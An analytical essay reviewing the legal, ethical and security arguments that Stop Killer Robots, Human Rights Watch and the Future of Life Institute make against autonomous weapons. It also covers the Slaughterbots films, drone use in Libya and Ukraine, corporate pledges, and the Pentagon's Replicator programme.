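# How Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute oppose commercially developed autonomous weapons

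## Who the campaigners are and the legal case they make

Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute lead the public campaign against autonomous weapons systems, which, once a person has activated them, use sensor data to select targets and apply force without a further human decision. All three organisations want a treaty that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch makes mainly legal arguments, many of which Stop Killer Robots has adopted, while the Future of Life Institute is more concerned about global security and the spread of cheap weapons.

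The legal campaign began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012), which investigates abuses by governments and armed groups, released *Losing Humanity* and asked governments to ban autonomous weapons before they existed. It produced this report and its later ones on the subject with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, followed in April 2013. Human Rights Watch helped to found it and coordinated it in its early years. The founders modelled it on the civil society campaigns that had led to bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2015). In Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), the philosopher Peter Asaro, now the coalition's vice-chair, counted 54 member groups from 25 countries. By the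 end of 2025 the coalition had its own secretariat in Geneva and, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, 301 member groups in 76 countries. Human Rights Watch sits on the nine-member steering committee with Amnesty International and the British group Article 36.

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. It entered the debate over autonomous weapons in July 2015 with an open letter, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by then, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported. The institute and the Stop Killer Robots coalition are allies with separate leaderships and some shared supporters. Article 36, for instance, supports the coalition and signed the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*.

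### Autonomous weapons, drones and targeting software

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a 61-page Human Rights Watch report, describes how an autonomous weapon finds and fires on a target. A person switches the system on, and software searches the readings from cameras, radar or heat sensors for something that fits its description of a target. When it finds a match, the weapon fires, and no operator approves or reviews the shot.

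A remotely piloted drone lacks that last step because its pilot, who may be on another continent, watches the picture and decides to fire. Many weapons fall in between, automating part of the work but keeping a radio link to a human who approves the attack. Jones (2020) noted in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that cutting this link gives a military longer range and a weapon that an enemy cannot disable by jamming its communications. Targeting software, usually called a "decision support system", produces names, locations or recommended strikes. A person then decides whether to attack, so the software falls outside the definition however quickly that person decides.

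The definition is broad enough to include defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which have shot at incoming munitions for years and which few people want to abolish. The campaigners therefore use a second idea, "meaningful human control", to separate tolerable autonomy from the intolerable kind. For Human Rights Watch, this means that the operator must understand how the system works, the system must behave predictably and reliably and allow the operator to intervene, and someone must limit the area, the duration and the types of target. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles while its crew stands by would plausibly meet these conditions, but a drone that spends a day roaming a city in search of armed men would not. Human Rights Watch does not specify how many hours or square kilometres are too many.

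Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) demanded an absolute ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and warned that armies would stretch any permitted use. That demand differs less from the organisation's present position than its stricter wording suggests. The older term covered only weapons without meaningful human control, and in a 2018 report Human Rights Watch already treated a duty to keep such control as equivalent to a ban on weapons that lack it. The technology has changed more than the position. In 2015 the organisation wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy among its examples of autonomous weapons with AI in critical functions.

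### Could a machine obey the law?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, imposes two duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that machines would fail both to distinguish fighters from civilians and to judge proportionality. Fighters in current wars often wear no uniform, so an attacker has to read intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which people can do because they recognise other people. Proportionality is harder, since a small change in the facts can change the lawful answer. Even the US Air Force calls it an "inherently subjective determination", and no programmer could anticipate every situation a weapon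 might face.

Defenders of the weapons answer that human soldiers are a poor standard because they panic and take revenge. They say a machine does neither, reacts faster, and can hold its fire because its own survival matters less. Human Rights Watch agrees that machines feel no fear or anger but replies that they also lack compassion, which restrains killing. Bonnie Docherty, lead author of the 2025 report, accepted in Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that soldiers and police "often egregiously violate human rights", but argued that people are at least able to respect rights and machines are not.

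The objection that a machine cannot understand what it is doing does not answer the precision argument, because it would apply even if the machine killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. But "precision" is also ambiguous here. A weapon can strike within a metre of its aim point and still have selected the wrong person, and the principle of distinction governs that selection. Human Rights Watch's pessimism on this point rests largely on expert opinion about what machines will never do. Part of it is out of date, since the 2015 argument assumed that humans must program a weapon's responses in advance, whereas the 2025 report also deals with systems that learn from data. The 2025 report still calls it "implausible" that machines could ever do these tasks adequately, but that is a forecast that better technology could refute. The UN Human Rights Committee was more careful in 2019.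 It said that states should not develop or use such weapons unless they had established that the use conforms with the right to life, a condition that a state might in principle meet.

Some lawyers point out that not every battlefield contains civilians. An autonomous torpedo hunting submarines, for example, does not need to read faces to tell civilians from combatants. Human Rights Watch responds that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lawful strike on a lone target in an empty desert, but even responsible armies then fired them into populated areas. This is good evidence of how armies behave once they own a weapon, but it supports limits on place and target at least as well as it supports a ban.

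Other critics question the need for new law because existing rules already forbid attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons for legality. Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing relies on the same rules to argue that using a system whose behaviour nobody can anticipate is unlawful even if no civilian dies. Existing law therefore covers the worst cases, but it is hard to apply. A legal review needs test results, and the briefing describes AI systems that are hard to test by the usual methods because engineers can rarely prove how they will behave, simulations cover only part of what may happen, and results from one war may not carry over to another. A general rule against indiscriminate weapons also leaves open whether a weapon that passes its tests may target people.

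### Police, protesters and biased sensors

Human Rights Watch expects the weapons to spread from armies to police forces and border guards. This is the main reason it turned from the law of war to human rights law, first in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) and more fully in 2025. Police work under tighter rules than soldiers and may use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life, proportionate to the threat, and a last resort. Human Rights Watch sees little prospect of a weapon talking someone down, as an officer can. It adds that a frightened person may not know how to behave in front of a machine, which may then mistake the fear for a threat.

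The problem is worse in crowds. A lawful protest can involve pushing, masks, helmets and mock weapons, and violent opponents can attack a peaceful march. A system that misjudged any of this would violate the right to peaceful assembly as well as the right to life. People might also stay home simply because an abusive government had such weapons. The Human Rights Committee firmly supported the campaigners' position in 2020, when it concluded that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against an assembly. The precision argument is also weakest here, because the police's task is to avoid shooting at all.

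The campaigners' discrimination argument starts from measured errors in existing systems. Researchers who tested three commercial systems for identifying gender found error rates of at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but above 20 percent for darker-skinned women in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. In another test that Human Rights Watch cites, a model that a weapon could use would have applied force to a person moving backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence. Bias can also affect men, since a system trained on military records full of male fighters may classify male civilians as combatants.

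These findings concern particular systems, most of them civilian, and developers can reduce such errors. Human soldiers and police have biases too. Human Rights Watch makes a stronger argument that a person may notice a colleague's prejudice and stop the shot, while an unsupervised system repeats its mistake wherever the same conditions recur. It also notes that the obvious remedy, collecting more data about the groups a system misreads, means more surveillance of those groups.

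The privacy argument is the weakest part of the case. Human Rights Watch argues that training and using AI weapons would require mass surveillance, which would be neither necessary nor proportionate. The worry is reasonable for systems that recognise individuals or infer who is a fighter, but a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters doesn't need personal data. Human Rights Watch also doubts that developing the weapons is a legitimate aim, but it bases this doubt on the other rights they would violate, so this part of the privacy argument can be no stronger than its arguments about those rights.

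### Who answers for a strike that nobody intended

The right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute grave violations and to give victims redress. Human Rights Watch's best-known argument is that autonomous weapons would open an "accountability gap" in meeting this obligation. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, to destroy troop carriers in a farming district. The drone has two hours to search and no radio link. Its software mistakes a bus full of farm workers for a troop carrier, and the drone hits it, killing fourteen people in a strike that nobody intended or foresaw.

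The drone itself cannot stand trial because a crime requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act, international courts generally try only human beings, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. Human Rights Watch therefore considers whether each of the people involved with the drone could be held responsible.

The commander, the most obvious person to hold responsible, would be directly guilty only if he or she sent the drone out intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. A second doctrine, command responsibility, covers superiors who knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. It fits badly because the drone committed no crime in the legal sense, which leaves no crime for the superior to be responsible for. Even if a court set that aside, the commander may have had no warning, and it is unclear whether an earlier mistake by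 one drone would count as notice about every drone with the same software. The commander also lacked the "effective control" that the doctrine requires, because nobody can punish a drone and, without a communications link, nobody could have called it off.

The operator who launched the weapon is in much the same position, because they neither intended nor foresaw that it would hit a bus. Even if there were evidence of intent, the operator and programmer could each blame the other. According to the 2025 report, machine learning makes responsibility even harder to assign, because an operator cannot see why an opaque system chose the bus and so could hardly have predicted that it would.

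The programmer of an autonomous weapon writes its code long before the weapon is used, and nobody can list every circumstance it will face. A programmer who acted maliciously would be liable, but one who failed to foresee what the weapon would do usually would not. Human Rights Watch cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming the programmer in such cases to holding parents responsible for children who have left home.

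Besides any criminal case, the families of the dead could sue the manufacturer in civil court. Human Rights Watch examines this option under United States law, which is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. The families would still probably lose. The US military is immune from suits over policy choices, combat and acts abroad. Its contractors are also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company hid no danger it knew about. A separate immunity covers wartime activities. Without these immunities, the families would have to prove a defect. Fourteen civilian deaths would not prove one, since the law of war permits some incidental deaths and the drone may have worked as designed. To challenge the design itself, the families would need expensive experts and, ideally, evidence of a safer comparable weapon.

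One of these protections, the one for approved designs, is weaker for commercial products. It can fail when the military rubber-stamps a company's design or buys a standard one off the shelf. In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected this to matter little, because it assumed that armies would help to design such complicated weapons. Its 2026 briefing instead describes defence ministries working closely with technology companies whose products began as civilian ones. A company that sells a finished product might therefore be easier to sue than the 2015 analysis implied, though the wartime immunity would still be an obstacle. The briefing adds that companies have a responsibility under UN principles to avoid contributing to abuses and should take extra care in conflict zones, but this standard of conduct does not give the families a right to sue.

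Human Rights Watch argues that if a state paid victims without asking who was at fault, the compensation would neither blame nor deter anyone. It concedes that responsibility for what happened to the bus would attach "relatively easily" to the state that used the drone, so the gap in responsibility concerns persons rather than states.

Governments and military lawyers have a good reply: commanders already answer for the weapons they choose. If someone releases an unsupervised drone in a district with buses, knowing that its software cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, the launch is itself an indiscriminate attack, and no theory about robot subordinates is needed. This reply covers reckless cases well. It does not cover honest mistakes, but neither does the law for ordinary weapons, since a gunner who in good faith mistakes a bus for a troop carrier generally commits no war crime. Human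 Rights Watch's own leading example of civil immunity is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner shot down by the warship USS *Vincennes*. The courts barred the passengers' heirs from suing the United States even though the ship had a human crew.

Autonomy therefore widens an existing accountability gap. When a person fires, a court can ask what the gunner saw and intended, and the answer is sometimes damning. The drone's shot has no gunner to question, and that will be true of every future model. Legislators could narrow the rest of the gap without a ban, by making reckless deployment a crime or withdrawing contractors' immunity. The gap would also matter less often as the weapons became better at avoiding unlawful strikes.

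### The objection that survives a perfect machine

One of Human Rights Watch's arguments is that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity even if they never hit the wrong target, because dignity concerns how someone comes to die as well as whether the killing was lawful. In its view, whoever takes a life should be able to grasp what a life is worth, and a machine cannot. It argues that a machine feels no compassion, carries no emotional burden afterwards, and acts on a description that its developers wrote or trained earlier without a particular person in mind.

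The dignity argument also applies to much ordinary killing in war. An artillery crew shelling map coordinates does not consider the worth of each soldier under the barrage. The usual answer is that a human still decided to fire and has to live with it, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a decision. The disagreement is over whether someone must deliberate about the particular people being attacked, at the time of the attack, or may deliberate in advance about a class of targets. Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings whose 2013 report shaped the debate, asked for a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which concedes that war does not always allow one. Anyone who thinks advance deliberation is enough will find the dignity argument weak, and no test of a weapon could change that person's mind. The argument does explain why the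 campaigners would prohibit weapons that target people even when a human keeps control, as would the Future of Life Institute.

Stop Killer Robots has broadened this into the idea of "digital dehumanisation". A sensor registers heat, weight, shape or sound rather than perceiving a person, and it triggers force when the reading matches a profile. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends when an algorithm uses it to pick a target. The same year, it extended its mandate from autonomous weapons to targeting software and the automation of harm in general. The concept suits this wider mandate but may be too broad, since an analyst with a spreadsheet can also reduce people to data points. It gives a reason to distrust the whole pipeline but doesn't distinguish the weapons at the end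 from the earlier stages.

Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing similarly leaves autonomous weapons aside and deals with AI that helps people choose targets. Besides inadequate testing, Human Rights Watch is concerned about speed and the quality of human judgement. Israel's Lavender system illustrates both concerns. According to reporting by +972 Magazine, it flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male. A person made every decision, but it is hard to see what their judgement added.

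Human Rights Watch also makes a legal argument about speed. Attackers must take all "feasible" precautions, and feasibility depends on the time available, but an army that chooses software that shortens this time should not use the lack of time as an excuse. The organisation wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they can guarantee meaningful human control, reliable data and transparency. A defender of the software could answer that it doesn't require checks to be limited to 20 seconds, and that faster analysis might free hours for verification if commanders chose to use them that way. According to the reported evidence, commanders did not use the time that way in the Lavender case.

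## The Slaughterbots films and the fear of cheap mass killing

Human Rights Watch's legal arguments mostly concern autonomous weapons that attack the wrong people. The Future of Life Institute worries more about weapons that work as intended, because a small group with enough of them could kill a great many people of its choosing. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped launch the institute's 2015 letter, has done the most to spread this argument. He called the campaign's early focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake" in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He expected governments to care more about a new threat to their security than about moral appeals.

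### Why removing the operator matters

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, armed quadcopters need no rare or expensive materials, so the letter warned that once one major power started building such weapons, others could mass-produce them too and some would reach the black market. It named terrorists, dictators and warlords intent on ethnic cleansing as likely users. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a category that excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

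Rifles are cheap and widespread too, but each one needs somebody to aim it, just as a piloted drone needs a pilot. An explosive-carrying drone costs about $500, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, so an attacker with $25 million could buy 50,000 of them. With 100 trained pilots, only 100 drones could fly at once. If each flight lasted 15 minutes, the pilots would need 125 hours nonstop to use them all, and long before then people would have taken shelter and defenders would have gone looking for the pilots. If software chose the targets, the attacker could launch all the drones together, and a bigger budget would allow a bigger attack. The extra electronics might double the price and halve the number of drones to 25,000, but that is still 250 times what the pilots could fly at once.

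Russell made the same point when Crowder (2017) interviewed him for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Once a machine can decide to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared such a weapon to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats an instruction as often as necessary.

This argument covers fewer cases than the letter might suggest. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. The argument therefore applies only to people who can obtain drones in factory quantities. It also doesn't cover large weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said he was "not too worried" about swarms of robot tanks, since at $9 million a tank there are far cheaper ways to flatten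 a city.

### The 2017 film

*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, launching a palm-sized drone on stage. The drone dodges his attempt to catch it, then fires a small explosive charge into a mannequin's head, and the audience applauds. He explains that it uses the same kind of cameras and facial recognition as a phone. He plays a video of the drones killing people and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys" (quoted in Labocine, *Slaughterbots*, 2017). He says nuclear weapons are obsolete because a $25 million order of drones can kill half a city.

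News reports and scenes of panic follow. Unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress from one party, then student activists whom the drones identify through their social media posts. Russell appears for about forty seconds at the end and says the film shows the result of combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist. He warns that "the window to act is closing fast."

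Russell thought of the film because he was frustrated with officials. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had never worried about that. Russell wrote a one-page outline, but he told Crowder that little of it survived and that the product launch was entirely the idea of the production company, Space Digital. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film once the script was roughly settled. All the drones in the film are computer-generated.

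Russell and the institute showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during UN talks on autonomous weapons. Russia's ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years!" Russell recalled in his 2022 essay that many of his AI colleagues, by contrast, thought the chief executive's presentation in the film was real.

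The film is unflattering about commercial weapons makers. Its salesman presents a weapon like a new phone, vouches for the target list himself, and has no visible control over the product once he has sold it. The film never explains how the drones get from his customers to the killers. Robert Marks, an engineer who favours developing such weapons, complained in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) that the film reduces their developers to stereotypical warmongers. That is a fair criticism of the character, but real companies have made similar sales pitches. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu drone with an "autonomous hit" capability and face recognition, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2022). Russell wanted arms control to involve companies, as it does in the chemical industry, where a manufacturer has to find out who is ordering 500 tons of a weapons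 precursor.

### The sequel and the Libya report

The institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, at the end of November 2021, shortly before another round of talks in Geneva. The title imitates a line of code that checks whether an object is a person and, if so, attacks it. The film shows several imagined attacks on civilians in a world where any group with a grudge can use the weapons. In it, the institute calls for a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, a demand that is more specific than the first film's and comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

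Critics had called the first film unrealistic and technically unfeasible. Jones (2021), in the institute's *Special Newsletter*, replied that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". The best-known evidence was a report that March by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. It described a 2020 offensive in which forces allied with the UN-recognised government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops, and drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel attributed these attacks either to piloted combat drones or to loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, which it classed as a lethal autonomous weapon. It said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

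The panel found that Turkey had supplied Kargu-2s in breach of the embargo, but it did not identify any attack in which a drone chose its own target, or anyone killed by such a drone. A Kargu-2 can also be flown manually, and the panel described it as a loitering munition in its list of illegal transfers. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes analysts who disagree about what probably happened. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel's report "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the drone was capable of it but "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way. Howitzers and rockets were hitting the same troops, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to any one weapon.

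Later writers dropped much of this uncertainty. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) described retreating forces as the victims of "a drone operating without human oversight", and used "likely" only for the claim that this was the first such use. Russell's 2022 essay added "autonomously" before the panel's phrase about hunting.

The institute's claim therefore goes further than the evidence. The ICRC, whose policy the sequel promotes, said in August 2021 that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, for limited periods and under close supervision. The Kargu is evidence against the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years, since a company was already selling a drone with the relevant functions. But the Kargu is the size of a dinner plate, and there were no reports of thousands of them attacking a city.

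### Scharre's objections and the reply

The film's best-known critic, Paul Scharre, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article for IEEE Spectrum, he accepted that the technology existed but called the film effective propaganda that failed as an argument for a ban. He argued that its plot depends on four assumptions about how people would behave: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, they would have no effective defence against the drones, they would fail to keep them from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to organise huge coordinated attacks.

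Scharre considered these assumptions "questionable, at best," and some of them fanciful. Governments were already learning to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. A second layer of defence would deal with the film's larger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the small ones through. He also doubted that a treaty would help. Terrorists could build crude autonomous weapons from hobby drones even if a treaty banned them, and a ban might not cover the weapons in the film, because they are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets.

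Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* summarises their argument that states do have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. They also considered Scharre's pessimism about treaties inconsistent with history. Russell's favourite precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, and Syria has used such weapons, but the treaty has kept large quantities off the market. He thought inspectors could do the same for drones by looking for mass production, though he conceded that they would not catch everyone who builds a few.

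In his last contribution to the debate, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre predicted that non-state groups would carry out more drone attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but probably none large enough to count as mass destruction.

### What the drones in Ukraine can do

The war in Ukraine has tested some of the claims in this exchange. Choussat reported in July 2026 that most small attack drones there still have a human pilot, who looks for targets on a video feed sent by radio or fibre-optic cable. In some models the pilot can then lock the software onto a target, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself even if jamming cuts the connection. This is called terminal guidance. It does not make the drone an autonomous weapon in the campaigners' sense, because a person has still chosen the target.

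Terminal guidance defeats much jamming but barely changes how many drones a given number of pilots can fly, since each drone still needs a pilot for most of its flight. The Saker Scout and the Lancet, which Human Rights Watch counts as autonomous, may need less human control, but they are not typical of the small drones that do most of the killing. Piloted drones have also been deadlier than Russell's argument might suggest. Choussat attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drone strikes. The need for pilots limits how many drones can attack at once, but piloted drones can still kill enormous numbers of people over several years.

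Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. Two armies under pressure to hurry have since fought for more than four years without fielding one in any numbers. Choussat attributes this to software that still struggles to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, or a real vehicle from a decoy, because an army cannot accept a weapon that attacks its own soldiers. This weakens Russell's remark that a slaughterbot would need to be only 50 percent reliable, though the remark may hold for someone who wants to massacre civilians and does not care which ones die. Choussat thinks that this cruder weapon is close but that most states have little use for it. The essay's admission that humans still do most of the flying is more credible because the essay argues for taking the danger seriously.

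No government is known to have stockpiled tiny drones for mass killing, so in that narrow sense Scharre has so far been right about mass production. The institute was right about cost. DSHR's Blog (2024) estimated that the war had made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper, and Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate.

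The evidence on defences is mixed. Up to three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, and Ukrainians have hung miles of netting over their roads, similar to Scharre's chicken wire. Yet drones are still the main cause of death in the war. Jamming doesn't stop drones that are controlled by cable or make their decisions on board, and nobody can put nets over every street and window in a city. Scharre was right that countermeasures exist, but defenders have to install them in the right place before an attack.

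Scharre's prediction about terrorists has held up. Armed groups have plenty of small piloted drones, but they have seldom used swarms, according to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*. Choussat still describes a mass attack on a city as something to prepare for.

Russell's case for a treaty has become harder to make because factories already mass-produce piloted drones legally, and making them autonomous may mostly require software. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," so an inspector counting airframes could not tell which kind a factory was making. A treaty could still forbid armies and companies to develop the targeting software or sell it openly, which would make a large arsenal harder to build and test. The ICRC's proposal answers Scharre's doubt about whether a ban would cover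 the weapons in the film, because it would prohibit targeting people, however accurately the weapon did it.

### Whether the films changed anything

There is no good evidence that either film changed public opinion or government policy. The first had more than two million views within six weeks, and the second passed two million in about eight days. Russell noticed that news outlets gradually began illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of pictures of the Terminator, which would be a modest success. An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 61 percent of adults across 26 countries opposed the weapons, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them had seen *Slaughterbots* or changed their minds because of it.

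Common Dreams reported that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the states calling for a ban during the 2017 Geneva talks, but no evidence links their decisions to the screening. In 2022, Russell wrote that nearly a decade of policy advocacy, public outreach and private meetings with experts had "yielded little progress so far."

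## What the campaigners say about companies and Replicator

The campaigners have also tried to cut off the supply of autonomous weapons by asking the people who build AI to refuse to work on them. Many people have signed pledges, but few of those promises have held once a government wanted the technology.

### Letters and pledges

In August 2017 the founders and chief executives of nearly 100 robotics and AI companies signed an open letter to the United Nations. Toby Walsh, who had helped to announce the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, organised it. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) lists Elon Musk and two founders of Google's DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, among the signatories. They warned of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" and implored governments to protect people from autonomous weapons. The letter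 did not commit its signatories to anything, so a founder could sign it and continue selling targeting software without contradiction.

The Future of Life Institute asked for more in its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of June 2018. Its 5,218 current signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was a stopgap until governments passed laws, and it has no inspectors or penalties. It also covers only weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", so a company could keep the promise while building the navigation, the target recognition and everything else short of removing the human.

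Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. It dropped the commitment in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the 2017 letter, co-wrote the blog post defending the change. Human Rights Watch responded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. Google's reversal supports that argument, since the company could drop its commitment without anyone's permission.

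Musk has moved closer to the military as well. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), its co-directors are Musk, former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril. Nothing in the 2017 letter rules this out, so signing it committed people to little.

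### What Replicator was for

Replicator was the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy autonomous systems in quantity. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 and promised to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose in use) within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to deter China, whose main advantage she described as mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) quotes her as wanting platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

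*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Replicator came about. Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, both have a stake in the outcome, but they write frankly about the bureaucracy. The Pentagon was used to paying for promising prototypes that never reached mass production. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, one of Hicks's advisers, suggested concentrating the department's leaders on a single ambitious project. Hicks chose drones and other uncrewed systems because the armed services had neglected them for decades and the Chinese company DJI had nearly monopolized the market for small ones. She kept the plan from most of the Pentagon until the speech so that nobody could weaken it.

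The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late, and the team had to take much of the first year's money from unspent funds in other programmes. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given awards to over 30. Three-quarters of the recipients were not traditional defence contractors, and many had never had a Pentagon contract.

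It is unclear whether Replicator met its target. A former official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the work, said that "hundreds" of systems had reached the military by the time he left in June 2025, two months before the deadline, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman maintain the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, but admit they don't know whether it delivered thousands on time. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had passed to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, partly because of delays.

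Replicator's successors are far bigger. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the new group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times what the group received the year before, according to DefenseScoop. Congress may not grant the request. In July 2026, the department put all its uncrewed systems under one manager, according to Seapower (2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts.

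The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo containing these dates and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress does nothing.

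### The question Hicks did not answer

In a second speech, on 6 September 2023, Hicks said that attritable autonomous systems and weapons "are not synonymous" because the systems have many other uses. A drone, for example, can carry a camera or a radio relay instead of a warhead. She also said that some of the systems would be armed, but left open whether those could choose their own targets.

Fourteen American civil society groups pressed her on this in March 2024, asking the department to state that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons. In Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program*, they argued that the software would face situations in battle that nobody had programmed it for. They were more worried about swarms, because it is hard to predict how networked autonomous systems will behave. They also thought that ambiguity about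 American intentions could itself start an arms race.

The Future of Life Institute signed the letter, but Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots did not. Only Public Citizen made the later accusation that "all signs point to" the Pentagon building killer robots through Replicator. It did so in a report by Savannah Wooten, which Truthout covered in *New Report Warns Against Pentagon Project Potentially Developing “Killer Robots”*. Wooten conceded in the report that it was not yet clear whether the technologies were intended for killing.

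In Human Rights Watch's best-known comment from those weeks, Mary Wareham told the New York Times that "outsourcing killing to machines" crossed a moral line. The newspaper published it on 27 August 2023, the day before Hicks announced Replicator. Klare quoted the comment in an account of Replicator, but Wareham was objecting to autonomous weapons in general, and her remark is not evidence about what Replicator bought.

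In May 2024 the Pentagon named the first Replicator system, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator normally picks the target. Replicator therefore included weapons, though not necessarily autonomous ones. The second batch of purchases, approved that summer, comes closer to what the 14 groups feared, because it emphasised software that lets different kinds of drone work together while an enemy attacks their communications. Such software could spread a human's orders through a swarm or let the swarm find its own targets, and the Pentagon kept most of the details secret.

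### Deterrence and "appropriate" judgment

The Pentagon's best reply is that in a war with China, American forces would be fighting far from home against a larger force. Thousands of cheap drones could deter an attack, but only if they kept working after losing contact with their operators. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that most uncrewed systems cannot do that. A military that refuses all autonomy may therefore be unable to use much of its drone fleet from the first day of a war.

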